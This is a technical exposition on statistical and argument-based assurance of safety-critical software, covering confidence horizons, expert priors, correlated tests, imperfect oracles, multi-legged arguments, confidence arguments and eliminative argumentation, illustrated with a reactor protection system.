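An operator can also start on a small scale and use the resulting record to justify wider operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) developed this argument for autonomous vehicles, and Rushby and colleagues had earlier outlined it for aircraft. The argument still needs a prior belief, such as a probability that the system is fault-free, but each period of safe operation supports a longer one.

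Bishop and colleagues calculate how much longer a system can operate before the assessed risk of a failure exceeds a chosen level. They call this period the confidence horizon and express it as a multiple of past failure-free operation. The next table gives the prior probability of fault-freeness that each horizon requires.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
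|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A modest prior is enough for a short horizon. When the horizon is 100 times longer than the record, the prior has to be almost as high as the required confidence, so the record contributes very little.

Suppose a new aircraft type has a 90 percent prior probability of being free of catastrophic software faults and has made 1,000 safe test flights. At 95 percent confidence, the assessor can support about three times as many further flights as have already been completed safely, which is another 3,000. If these are safe, the total of 4,000 flights supports 12,000 more, and the stage after that supports 48,000. If every stage is safe, the total passes 100 million flights in the ninth.

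The total chance of failure over nine stages with a 5 percent risk each cannot exceed 10 percent, because the type had a 90 percent chance of being fault-free from the start. Compounding the nine risks gives 37 percent, which is too high because the 5 percent is a worst case for each stage separately, and no single faulty system can be the worst for all of them. A fault can still eventually cause a failure when the operator works in stages, but fewer aircraft may be flying when it does, and the operator can ground them.

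A growing fleet shortens the horizon in calendar time, because future flights accumulate faster than past ones did, so an operator has to include any planned expansion in the calculation. With a constant number of aircraft, a horizon of three times the flights on record means that one safe year supports three more. With aircraft joining at a constant rate, total flights grow with the square of time, and one safe year supports √(3 + 1) − 1 = 1 more year. After five safe years, doubling the rate at which new aircraft join would shorten the horizon from five years to about four.

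The first stage is the weakest. If the system has a 90 percent probability of being fault-free and no record, its worst-case chance of surviving one demand is 90 percent, because a faulty system might fail on the first demand. An operator who requires a 95 percent chance needs tests, or another belief about how bad a faulty system could be. Bishop and colleagues describe the decision to operate as a "gamble", and note that early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive development, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

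Strigini (2025) gives an example of the size of this risk. An assessor is 90 percent confident that the chance of a mishap per mission is 10⁻⁷, but thinks it would be 10⁻² if the argument were wrong. The expected risk on the first mission is then about 10⁻³, or 10,000 times the claimed figure, and there is a 6 percent chance of a mishap within the first 100 missions. If none occurs, the expected risk per mission falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and after 500 missions without a mishap it is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. People on the early missions therefore bear most of the risk, and their experience benefits those on later missions.

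A record of past operation also supports claims about future operation only if the system and its use stay the same. A software update or a new route can introduce failures that were impossible before, so after such a change the assessor needs a separate argument that the old record still applies.

### Asking experts for probabilities

All of these sources leave some number to expert judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo report that people judge probabilities well mainly in fields, such as weather forecasting and bookmaking, where they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. An expert in critical software sees few systems in a career, hardly any of which have a pfd near 1, and never learns the true pfd of the most reliable ones.

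Overconfidence is hard to detect in an engineer's stated probabilities. Suppose an engineer makes one claim about each of 20 systems with 99 percent confidence, but only 95 percent of the claims this engineer makes with that confidence are true. There is still a 36 percent chance that all 20 turn out to be true. More extreme probabilities are even harder to check, since testing 99.99 percent confidence would take tens of thousands of claims.

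Experts get little feedback on a probability of fault-freeness either, because a long record without failures is consistent with both a fault-free system and a very reliable one with faults. Asking for a frequency instead, as Rushby and colleagues proposed, at least ties the question to a group of systems that an expert can picture, but it does not give the expert the missing experience.

Experts need to supply only a few numbers for CBI, but Zhao and colleagues show that good evidence can be useless if they supply too few. The assessor has to include enough prior beliefs for the evidence to be useful, while keeping the set small enough to defend.

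If experts give different figures, the assessor can use the lowest and run more tests. For a protection system with a fast simulator, this may be easier than settling the disagreement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The prior must not include evidence that the assessor will add later. Suppose that design and verification justify 78.5 percent confidence in a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. The assessor sees the first 1,000 tests succeed and then writes down 90 percent as the prior. They then enter all 2,663 successes, including the first 1,000, and report 99 percent confidence in 10⁻³. The correct figure is 97.6 percent, which leaves about two and a half times as much doubt as they reported. To justify 99 percent, they would need 3,663 successes, 1,000 more than they observed.

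This mistake is easy to make because test results are a natural reason to believe in fault-freeness. Littlewood and Rushby list the absence of failures in testing among the evidence for a possibly perfect channel. Using the tests this way is reasonable as long as the assessor doesn't also use them in a Bayesian update. With bootstrapping, an operator might raise the probability of fault-freeness after a good first year and still count that year as past operation. With similar systems, an assessor might mistakenly include the new system's own tests in the record of the process.

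Salako and colleagues warn against the related mistake of trying several forms of belief and keeping the one that gives the best result. They call this "unethical and dangerous" and insist that the assessor choose the form from the prior evidence alone. An assessor can guard against both mistakes by writing down the beliefs, and the evidence for each, before seeing any test results. If the prior has to change later, the assessor should be able to name the new evidence and show that it is not already in the test record.

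## Doubt about the tests themselves

The classical count of 4,603 failure-free demands holds only if the simulated demands match real use, the tested system is the one the plant runs, the outcomes are independent, and the oracle detects every failure. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) want a safety case to document conditions like these alongside the count. Assessors have told them that many developers would rather just "put in the numbers" from operating experience.

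A failure-free record cannot confirm the conditions, because unrealistic demands or a bad oracle can also produce one. The assessor has to support each condition with other evidence.

### Demands that differ from real use

Suppose 1 real demand in 100 starts with a slow leak, and the system fails on a fifth of these demands and no others. Its pfd is 0.002, twice the claimed limit. It has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing 4,603 realistic tests. If the simulator produces slow leaks at a tenth of the real rate, the chance of passing rises to 40 percent, and if it never produces them, the system is certain to pass.

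Engineers who add difficult demands to the tests will usually overestimate the pfd instead, which is safe but may lead them to reject a good system.

An assessor can allow for some mismatch between the tests and real use. If no kind of demand is more than twice as common in real use as in the tests, the real pfd is at most twice the pfd under test conditions. Showing a pfd of 1 in 2,000 under test conditions is then enough to support 1 in 1,000 in real use, and takes about 9,200 tests at 99 percent confidence. This allowance doesn't cover kinds of demand that the tests leave out.

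Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of such a gap. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A supplier's operating history usually leaves the mode out. If the combination occasionally arises at a new site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs match the history in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar.

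Engineers can check the simulated demands against plant records. Real demands on a protection system are rare, so these records are short, and the operational profile depends partly on a model of how accidents begin.

### A system that differs from the one tested

The installed system may run a later version of the program than the one tested, use different settings, or receive signals that the test equipment did not reproduce. Nobody can say in advance whether such a difference raises or lowers the pfd.

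Some differences are hard to foresee. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with a good GPS signal would never have revealed the dependence.

If the assessor has 1 percent doubt that the test record applies to the installed system, in the worst case this adds to the doubt left by the tests. Confidence of 99 percent then becomes about 98 percent, and more tests on the same equipment will not remove the added doubt. Engineers can reduce it by checking that the installed program and its settings match the ones they tested, and by varying the surroundings during tests, as the assessors did with the jammer.

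### Outcomes that depend on one another

Failures often cluster. A run of similar inputs may all trigger the same fault, or one failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. Salako and Zhao represent this with a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which each outcome can affect the one after it. If p is the pfd and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure, the chance of passing n tests is

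(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor is the chance of passing the first test, and the expression in brackets is the chance that a success is followed by another. If λ equals p, a failure doesn't make another more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, as for independent tests. If λ is larger than p, failures come in bursts. The next table shows the model's results for a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000.

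| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average burst of failures | Chance of passing 4,603 tests | Tests needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 1% | 4,603 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | about 9,200 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% | about 46,000 |
| 1 | Never ends | 99.9% | No number is enough |

The pfd is the same in every row, so longer bursts are also fewer. A test run is then more likely to fall between two bursts.

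An assessor seldom knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a probability that outcomes are positively correlated, meaning that failures cluster, and then find the worst prior consistent with it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who can state only one belief about the pfd. In the running example, that belief is 90 percent confidence in a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. Their formula then gives these worst-case confidences in 10⁻³:

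| Failure-free demands | Independence certain | 1% belief in clustering | 1% belief in clustering, with the 90% belief in a pfd of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 4,603 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.99% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.99% | 38% | 98.9% |

With a 1 percent belief in clustering, confidence peaks at about 98.1 percent and then falls. If the belief in clustering is above about half a percent, no number of successes gives 99 percent confidence.

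Confidence falls because the assessor has not ruled out an extreme case. The worst prior puts the 1 percent on a system that only just violates the claim and either passes every test or fails every test. This system has a 99.9 percent chance of passing any number of tests. A good system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and independent outcomes would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 tests, so after a very long clean record the good system becomes the less likely explanation. A fault-free system never fails, so confidence does not fall in the last column.

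Salako and Zhao give a more dramatic example with 100,000 failure-free tests and an assessor who gives no probability to fault-freeness. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99 percent confident that the pfd is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Giving a 0.35 percent probability to clustered outcomes raises that limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. In contrast, a belief that outcomes tend to alternate between success and failure has almost no effect when every test succeeds.

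Salako and Zhao use the all-or-nothing system, which few engineers would take literally, to stand for much more believable possibilities, such as a test generator that produces only easy demands or an oracle that never notices failures. In their model, each outcome depends only on the one before and the dependence never changes, so the model cannot represent a software update or a season of harsher operating conditions. The numbers are best read as a check on how much a claim depends on assuming independence.

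An assessor can avoid the fall by justifying a limit on how long bursts last. If bursts average at most two failures, the 1 percent belief in clustering raises the number of tests needed for 99 percent confidence only from 2,663 to about 3,000. A limit of ten is too high, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ and bursts of ten failures starts a burst only about once in 10,000 tests. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and independent failures fails about as often, so an assessor cannot tell the two apart from a failure-free record.

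Independence is easier to justify for protection systems than for most others, because demands are rare and the system can return to the same state after each one. In testing, engineers can support independence by resetting the system between demands and drawing each demand at random, but they should check that the reset is complete. Ladkin and Littlewood relay an account that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to seed random numbers, so a restart does not return it to a fixed state.

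Assessors can detect clustering only when tests fail. Several failures in a row suggest clustering, while an isolated failure among many successes rules out a system that either always passes or always fails. Salako and Zhao show that a few failures can therefore let confidence eventually approach 100 percent in cases where failure-free testing could not. This takes many more tests, and it doesn't happen if the assessor's initial belief in clustering was too strong.

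### An oracle that misses failures

A test oracle can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. False alarms make the system look worse than it is, but engineers usually discover them when they investigate the supposed failure. Because missed failures leave no trace in the log, the system looks better than it is.

If an oracle misses half of all failures at random, the operator needs about twice as many tests. An oracle that always misses the same kind of failure is a more serious problem. This can easily happen when engineers derive both the program and the oracle from one specification. If the specification gives the wrong temperature limit, the program will shut the reactor down too late, and the oracle will record a success every time.

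Bloomfield and Rushby model this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. In their network the correctness of the system and of the oracle both depend on the specification, and the test result depends on the system and the oracle. A further quantity is the testability of the specification, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to reveal errors. They give the specification a 99 percent chance of being correct, and use these inputs:

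| | If the specification is correct | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that assessors rate testability as high | 95% | 20% |
| Chance that the oracle is correct, with high testability | 99% | 2% |
| Chance that the oracle is correct, with low testability | 70% | 1% |

A faulty system has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests if the oracle is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby report that this chance rises to 33.07 percent when cases with a wrong oracle are included. The oracle is wrong in about 3 percent of all cases but in about 35 percent of those where the system is faulty, because a wrong specification often causes errors in both the system and the oracle.

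If engineers must establish high testability before they start testing, the chance that a faulty system passes falls to 13.33 percent. The check screens out many of the wrong specifications, so the oracle is wrong in only about 10 percent of the cases where the system is faulty. The check also reduces false rejections. The chance that a system that fails the tests is correct falls from 59 percent to 36 percent.

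These inputs are illustrative, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they were "plucked from the air". The published example lists a 30 percent chance that a faulty system passes with a bad oracle, but the reported results require about 86 percent. With 30 percent, the chance that a faulty system passes would be 13.7 percent without the testability check and 7.6 percent with it. Checking the specification first helps with either figure, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

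Engineers can also test the oracle by running versions of the program with deliberate faults and counting how many of the faults the oracle catches. This works for the kinds of fault they think to insert. To find a misunderstanding in the specification, they need people who did not write it to work out the correct responses from the plant's physics.

### Adding a second line of argument

Another response to doubt about the tests is to use a multi-legged argument, which supports the same claim in different ways. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this to the idea that two heads are better than one. An earlier British defence standard, 00-55, suggested combining statistical testing with a logical proof that the program is correct.

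Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, use a Bayesian network to examine an argument with two legs, testing and verification. The claim is that the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³. The testing leg consists of 4,602 failure-free tests, and the verification leg is a successful check of the program against its specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

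In the most favourable example, each leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt and the two together leave 4.5 percent. If the legs were fully independent, multiplying the doubts would give 1.4 percent. But even the 4.5 percent depends on the odd assumption that the oracle is wrong 62 percent of the time when the specification is correct and only 29 percent of the time when the specification is wrong. The reverse is more plausible, because engineers usually build the oracle from the specification.

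The following results from Littlewood and Wright's formula show how much this matters. The overall chance of a correct specification stays at 65 percent and that of a correct oracle at 50 percent, and only the connection between them changes.

| Doubt about the claim | Wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely | No connection | Wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
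| Verification alone | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Testing alone | 12.4% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| Both | 4.5% | 6.9% | 9.1% |

In the last column, the oracle is wrong 71 percent of the time when the specification is wrong and 38 percent of the time when it is correct. The second leg then removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. Littlewood and Wright's other examples, which do assume such a connection, show smaller gains. In one, adding verification to testing reduces doubt from 7.4 to 6.2 percent, and in another from 20 to 19 percent. An operator should therefore ask which assumptions a second leg shares with the first before paying for it, because a proof against the same specification that produced the oracle may add little.

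### When good results lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favourable evidence makes the claim less credible. In one, an assessor starts with 99.6 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³. After 17,921 tests without a failure, confidence falls to 66.8 percent.

The assessor in this example expected a pfd of about 4 in 10,000 if the specification was correct, and so about seven failures in a test of this length. They also thought the system was very unlikely to be fault-free. A log with no failures is therefore surprising enough that the oracle may well have missed some, and the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6 percent to 47 percent. In this assessor's prior, a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification usually means a very unreliable system.

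Adding a second leg to an argument can also lower confidence. In another example, the assessor starts with 80 percent confidence. Verification alone would raise this to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96 percent, but both together raise it to only 96.7 percent. The assessor thought the program was unlikely to be perfect and so would probably fail verification against a correct specification, but that any program would pass against a wrong one. Successful verification therefore increases the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04 to 3.7 percent.

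Littlewood and Wright searched for these examples by computer, and acknowledge that some of the inputs are probably unlike any real expert's beliefs. They leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. Their pessimistic assumptions about a wrong oracle and a wrong specification also make the effect stronger. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a helpful verification leg reduced confidence. They also prove that failure-free tests can never reduce confidence in a claim that the system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes.

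The examples still suggest that, as a precaution, the assessor should write down the expected number of failures before testing starts. If they expect seven and the log shows none, the operator should check the oracle before running more tests.

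## Writing a separate confidence argument

An operator who has checked the simulator, the oracle and the installed program must record those checks in the safety case. Engineers usually mix them in with the claims about the reactor. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed writing two arguments instead. The safety argument explains how the system controls each hazard, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

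Proponents of separate arguments say that engineers writing a single argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The argument grows until reviewers struggle to trace the reasoning from a hazard to the evidence and can easily overlook a missing step. The proposal therefore limits the safety argument to claims about the system and its parts, such as "The system shuts the reactor down when coolant pressure falls below the limit." A claim such as "The testers were independent of the developers" goes in the confidence argument. A test report may appear in the safety argument as evidence, but the reasons for trusting it go in the confidence argument.

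### Claim points and assurance deficits

The confidence argument connects to the safety argument at assurance claim points, which are named marks on the safety argument's links. Each link represents an assertion that a reader could dispute.

| Link | What it asserts | Example for the protection system |
|---|---|---|
| From a claim to its subclaims | The subclaims are enough to support the claim | Responding correctly to every listed condition makes the system safe to use |
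| From a claim to its context | The background information is correct and suits this use | The list of conditions that require a shutdown |
| From a claim to its evidence | The evidence is trustworthy and supports the claim | The log of 4,603 failure-free simulated demands |

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in one of these assertions. The gap may or may not hide a fault. For example, the claim that a program always returns a value has a deficit if nobody has checked the code for infinite loops. The check might support the claim or refute it, so engineers can also use a list of deficits to decide where to look for evidence against their own case.

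At each claim point, the writer gives reasons to believe the assertion, shows that someone has looked for deficits, and explains why the remaining ones are acceptable. For evidence, the writer does this once for its trustworthiness and again for its relevance. Hawkins and colleagues separate the two because it is generally easier to show that evidence is trustworthy than that it is the right evidence for the claim. They leave quantifying these judgements to others.

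### Following one test log through its claim point

Suppose the safety argument includes the claim that the protection system has a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000, with the log as evidence. The engineers put a claim point on the link between the claim and the log, and list what they do not know. Hawkins and colleagues allow four ways to treat a deficit, and this example uses each once.

| Deficit | What the engineers do | What changes |
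|---|---|---|
| The oracle may miss failures | Run 50 versions of the program with deliberate faults; the oracle catches all 50 | The confidence argument gains evidence |
| The program and the oracle come from the same specification | Ask physicists to work out the correct responses without using it, and compare them with the system's | The safety argument gains an independent source of evidence |
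| The simulator did not cover start-up at reduced pressure | Prohibit such start-ups until the tests include them | The plant's operation |
| Nobody can show that the software copes when several sensors fail together | Add a hard-wired shutdown that does not use the software | The system's design |

These treatments reduce the deficits but do not eliminate them. Even after the oracle catches 50 faults out of 50, the engineers can be only 95 percent confident that it misses at most about 6 percent of similar faults.

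Engineers could go on collecting evidence forever, so at some point they have to accept the remaining deficits. The proposal lets them accept a deficit if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument hardly depends on the assertion. The cost of further work should also be in proportion to the risk. For example, the log may contain copying errors. The engineers could accept this deficit after comparing a sample of entries with the simulator's own recordings, because a copying error would rarely turn a failure into a believable success.

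### The case for and against separation

In this example the safety argument contains one claim and one reference to a log, however long the discussion of the oracle becomes. A reviewer who doubts the oracle knows where to look, and a claim point without a confidence argument is an obvious gap.

Hawkins and colleagues also want the overall confidence argument to address whether several lines of evidence share a deficit. This matters because Littlewood and Wright found that a second line of argument may remove little doubt if it relies on the same specification as the first. In the safety argument alone, testing and verification can look like independent support even when they share a specification.

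The safety and confidence arguments can also become inconsistent if only one is updated. Suppose the operator installs a new version of the program, repeats the tests and cites the new log in the safety argument. The confidence argument attached to the claim point may still describe an oracle check done for the old version. Someone has to review every affected link whenever the system or its evidence changes.

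Another difficulty is that the confidence argument itself needs support. A critic could ask why anyone should trust the engineers who inserted the 50 faults, and then why anyone should trust the answer. Hawkins and colleagues stop giving supporting reasons once no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document is positive evidence. This standard is low because even weak evidence is positive, so the case for confidence depends mostly on the discussion of deficits.

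The method also encourages boilerplate. The published template for one item of evidence has nine claims before the writer discusses any particular deficit, so a case with 20 items would need 180 claims. Writers under time pressure may copy the same wording from one claim point to the next. Hawkins and colleagues accept that writers may not be able to cover every assertion in a large case, and suggest giving priority to the parts that reduce risk most.

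It is also hard to decide what belongs in which argument. If the list of shutdown conditions leaves one out, the reactor is less safe, yet this scheme puts the reasons to think the list is complete in the confidence argument. Someone who reads only the shorter safety argument could miss the assumption that the list is complete, on which everything else depends. It is therefore safer to use the separation to organise the case than to let readers skip one of the arguments.

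Engineers have adopted the idea anyway. The third version of SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used notation for drawing safety arguments, introduced claim points. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds similar links from the design-time risk argument to a separate argument about operation.

### Building confidence by removing doubts

Engineers can also start from the reasons to doubt a claim. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein treat a claim as justified only to the extent that people have eliminated those reasons. Francis Bacon inspired the approach, which is now known as eliminative argumentation. Under this approach, a successful test supports a claim only if engineers can name a doubt that it removes.

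A defeater is a specific reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a report that the protection system has missed a real demand. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the log came from another version of the program. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the simulator never produced slow leaks, even a fully accurate log provides no evidence about them.

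Engineers draw the claims, evidence, inferences and defeaters in a confidence map. They break each doubt into narrower ones until they think any further doubt would not be credible.

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) reproduces one of these maps for a system that must have a failure probability below 0.001 with 99 percent certainty. One branch rests on 4,603 random tests without a failure, and the other on the absence of errors. The second branch includes a static analysis that found no errors, along with two reasons to doubt it: the tools may miss some errors, and engineers may not have analysed all the code.

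Goodenough and colleagues summarise a map by counting the doubts that have been eliminated. In their example of a medical device's keypad, engineers have eliminated four of the six doubts about whether the key markings are clear. The researchers write this as 4|6 and read it as "four out of six", but they don't mean it as a fraction or a probability that the claim is true. They care mainly about the two remaining doubts, which are that the people in the trials were untypical and that the conditions of use were untypical.

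Graydon, who also worked on the 2011 proposal for separate arguments, shows how such counts can mislead. They give equal weight to the serious possibility that the wrong version of the software was tested and the very remote possibility that a random memory error corrupted the test report without anyone noticing. The notation is based on the work of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it to rank hypotheses that faced the same ordered series of tests. He did not add or compare counts across different subjects.

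The reliability map shows the same problem. It splits the tests into runs of 4,100 and 503, with a separate doubt about each. By the classical calculation, the long run alone gives 98.3 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³, and the short run alone gives 39.5 percent. Counting each run as one doubt removed would make them appear to contribute equally. Counts may still help engineers track unfinished work, but a reviewer needs to read the doubts themselves.

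### Conditions and challenges inside one argument

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, keeps the conditions for a step inside the main argument. A sideclaim states what must be true for the step to be valid, and the method reads each step as

(sideclaim and all subclaims) → claim

If a step in the argument divides a safety claim into one subclaim per hazard, the sideclaim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them both separately and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a sideclaim has the same logical role as any other subclaim, so the safety claim is unsupported without it. Making this explicit helps keep readers from treating a missing hazard as a side issue.

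They also separate what engineers measured from what they conclude. For the protection system, the measured claim is that the simulator presented 4,603 demands and the oracle reported no failures. The useful claim is that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence. The sideclaim for the step between them is that the tests met the conditions required for the classical count, such as realistic demands and a reliable oracle.

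Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this step with a story from the Second World War. American aircraft were returning with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the extra armour should go on the engines, not on the fuselage, where the damage seemed to show it was needed. Engineers had measured only the aircraft that came back, and Wald reasoned that the aircraft hit in the engines were the ones that did not.

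Challengers then look for defeaters. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby let a challenger attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even if the challenger can say at first only that something seems wrong. The affected claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim.

For example, a challenger might object that plant records contain slow leaks but the simulator produced none. If the objection is correct, the engineers must change the tests, the argument or the system. The claim about the pfd is then unsupported, but it could still be true because the system might handle slow leaks well. If the objection is wrong, the engineers refute it with evidence and may keep the exchange as a note for later reviewers with the same worry.

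Some doubts remain after this process. Bloomfield and Rushby classify them by risk, which combines how likely a doubt is to be justified with how bad the consequences would be if it were.

| Class | Meaning | Treatment or example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern | Engineers must remove it or reduce the risk |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | People judging results that a static analysis tool could not settle: 10 might be acceptable, but not 100 |
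| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | Engineers may accept the group |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Warnings about programming style |

Experts set the threshold by judgement. Because the scheme assesses doubts in groups, a reviewer should also check whether several groups that are each manageable would together exceed it.

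The final standard is "indefeasible" justification. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the support must be so strong, and the objections so thoroughly answered, that no credible new information would change the decision. Doubts may remain as long as people have identified and consciously accepted them.

Developers can use this standard to decide when to stop, but they cannot prove that they have met it, because they would have to judge the credibility of objections nobody has thought of yet. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar limit in hazard analysis, where engineers can say only that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

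### Whether answering a doubt raises confidence

Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence grows as engineers eliminate doubts, but Bloomfield and colleagues hold that refuting a defeater leaves the original case "unscathed", so the argument is exactly as good as before. The difference depends partly on whether the assessor had already allowed for the doubt.

Suppose an assessor is 97 percent confident in the pfd claim and has never considered that the log might come from an older version of the program. When a reviewer suggests this, the assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it did, and would be only 60 percent confident in the claim if so. Confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 93.3 percent. A check then shows that the versions match, and confidence returns to 97 percent. An assessor who had allowed for the possibility from the start would have begun at 93.3 percent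 and risen to 97 percent after the check.

A search for doubts can also raise confidence when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, and a team of challengers would find such a flaw half the time. If they find none, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 percent. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 9.1 percent. The gain depends on how likely the search was to find a real flaw, so refuting 20 far-fetched objections adds almost nothing.

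### What a reviewer can check

There is little evidence that these methods improve reviews. Hawkins and colleagues reported only "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller safety argument, without measuring either. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* is BlackBerry QNX's account of its own practice of asking engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias works in favour of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby mention successful uses of eliminative argumentation on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but say that the use of defeaters needs further evaluation.

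Successful use shows that engineers can apply a method to a real system. To learn whether the method helps reviewers, researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give different versions of the case to comparable groups, and count how many flaws each group finds.

Hawkins now expects better processes to help more than new notations. His *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. A confidence argument can have all of these weaknesses, so reviewers have to examine it as critically as the safety argument.

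An empty confidence argument often consists of sentences that would fit any system. If a reviewer could replace "protection system" with "insulin pump" and nothing would become false, the writer has probably filled in a template. Another bad sign is a statement that all remaining deficits are acceptable, with no list of them. If no deficit ever led to a new test, a restriction on use or a change in the design, the engineers may have written the argument after making every decision.

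A reviewer can find circular reasoning by tracing each reason back to its source. For example, it would be circular to cite the failure-free log as proof that the oracle works.

Circularity can be harder to see. In an example about an insulin pump, Hawkins and colleagues accept the small risk that word-processing software has corrupted the design document, partly because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error. The tests would do so only if the testers did not take the expected results from the same document.

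A reviewer can also test how strongly evidence supports a claim by asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. In the pump example, one reason for accepting the risk of patients altering their pumps is that there are no reports of tampering. The lack of reports is good evidence only if someone would notice and report a change, for instance because clinics inspect returned pumps.

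A confidence argument written to persuade may answer many weak objections and leave out the awkward ones. Before reading the listed deficits, a reviewer can choose a few important claim points and write down their own doubts about them. If the case omits the obvious doubts, the search for deficits was probably poor. The reviewer can also ask who identified each listed deficit, and whether they did so before or after seeing the test results.

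Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement" that records their decision and reasons. It includes how the assessor explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the case. For the protection system, that evidence might include a failure on a realistic slow leak, or a deliberate fault that the oracle missed. An assessor who cannot name any such evidence is not ready to accept the claim.

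## Calculating confidence through an argument

An assessor who has worked through the objections to a safety case has many separate judgements. They may be 90 percent sure of the specification, 85 percent sure of the program and 80 percent sure of the test equipment. Someone deciding whether to run the reactor needs a single judgement about the top claim. Researchers have proposed many methods for calculating one, and for the same inputs the results can range from little more than 50 percent confidence to near certainty.

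### A probability inside the claim or outside it

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a calculation method for Assurance 2.0. They distinguish two uses of probability. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, as in "the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000", and a statistical theory cited in the argument justifies it. In an external assessment, the assessor assigns a confidence to a claim that contains no number, such as "the program meets its specification".

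Some claims already state a confidence, such as "the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence". An external assessment of such a claim can still matter, although Bloomfield and Rushby think it seems redundant. Suppose the 99 percent comes from a Bayesian calculation that assumes realistic tests and a sound oracle. An assessor who is only 95 percent sure of those assumptions, and gives the claim no credit if they fail, has 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, confidence in the pfd bound.

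### From evidence to a claim

An external assessment starts with the evidence and works upwards. For a claim that rests on one subclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply three numbers:

confidence in the claim = confidence in the subclaim × strength of the inference × confidence in the sideclaim

In one example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. The subclaim is that the tests exercised the program thoroughly, with confidence 0.8. The sideclaim is that the testers measured this on the code the machine runs, not on the source code, with confidence 0.9. The inference from thorough testing to the absence of unreachable code has a strength of 0.95. Confidence in the claim is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684.

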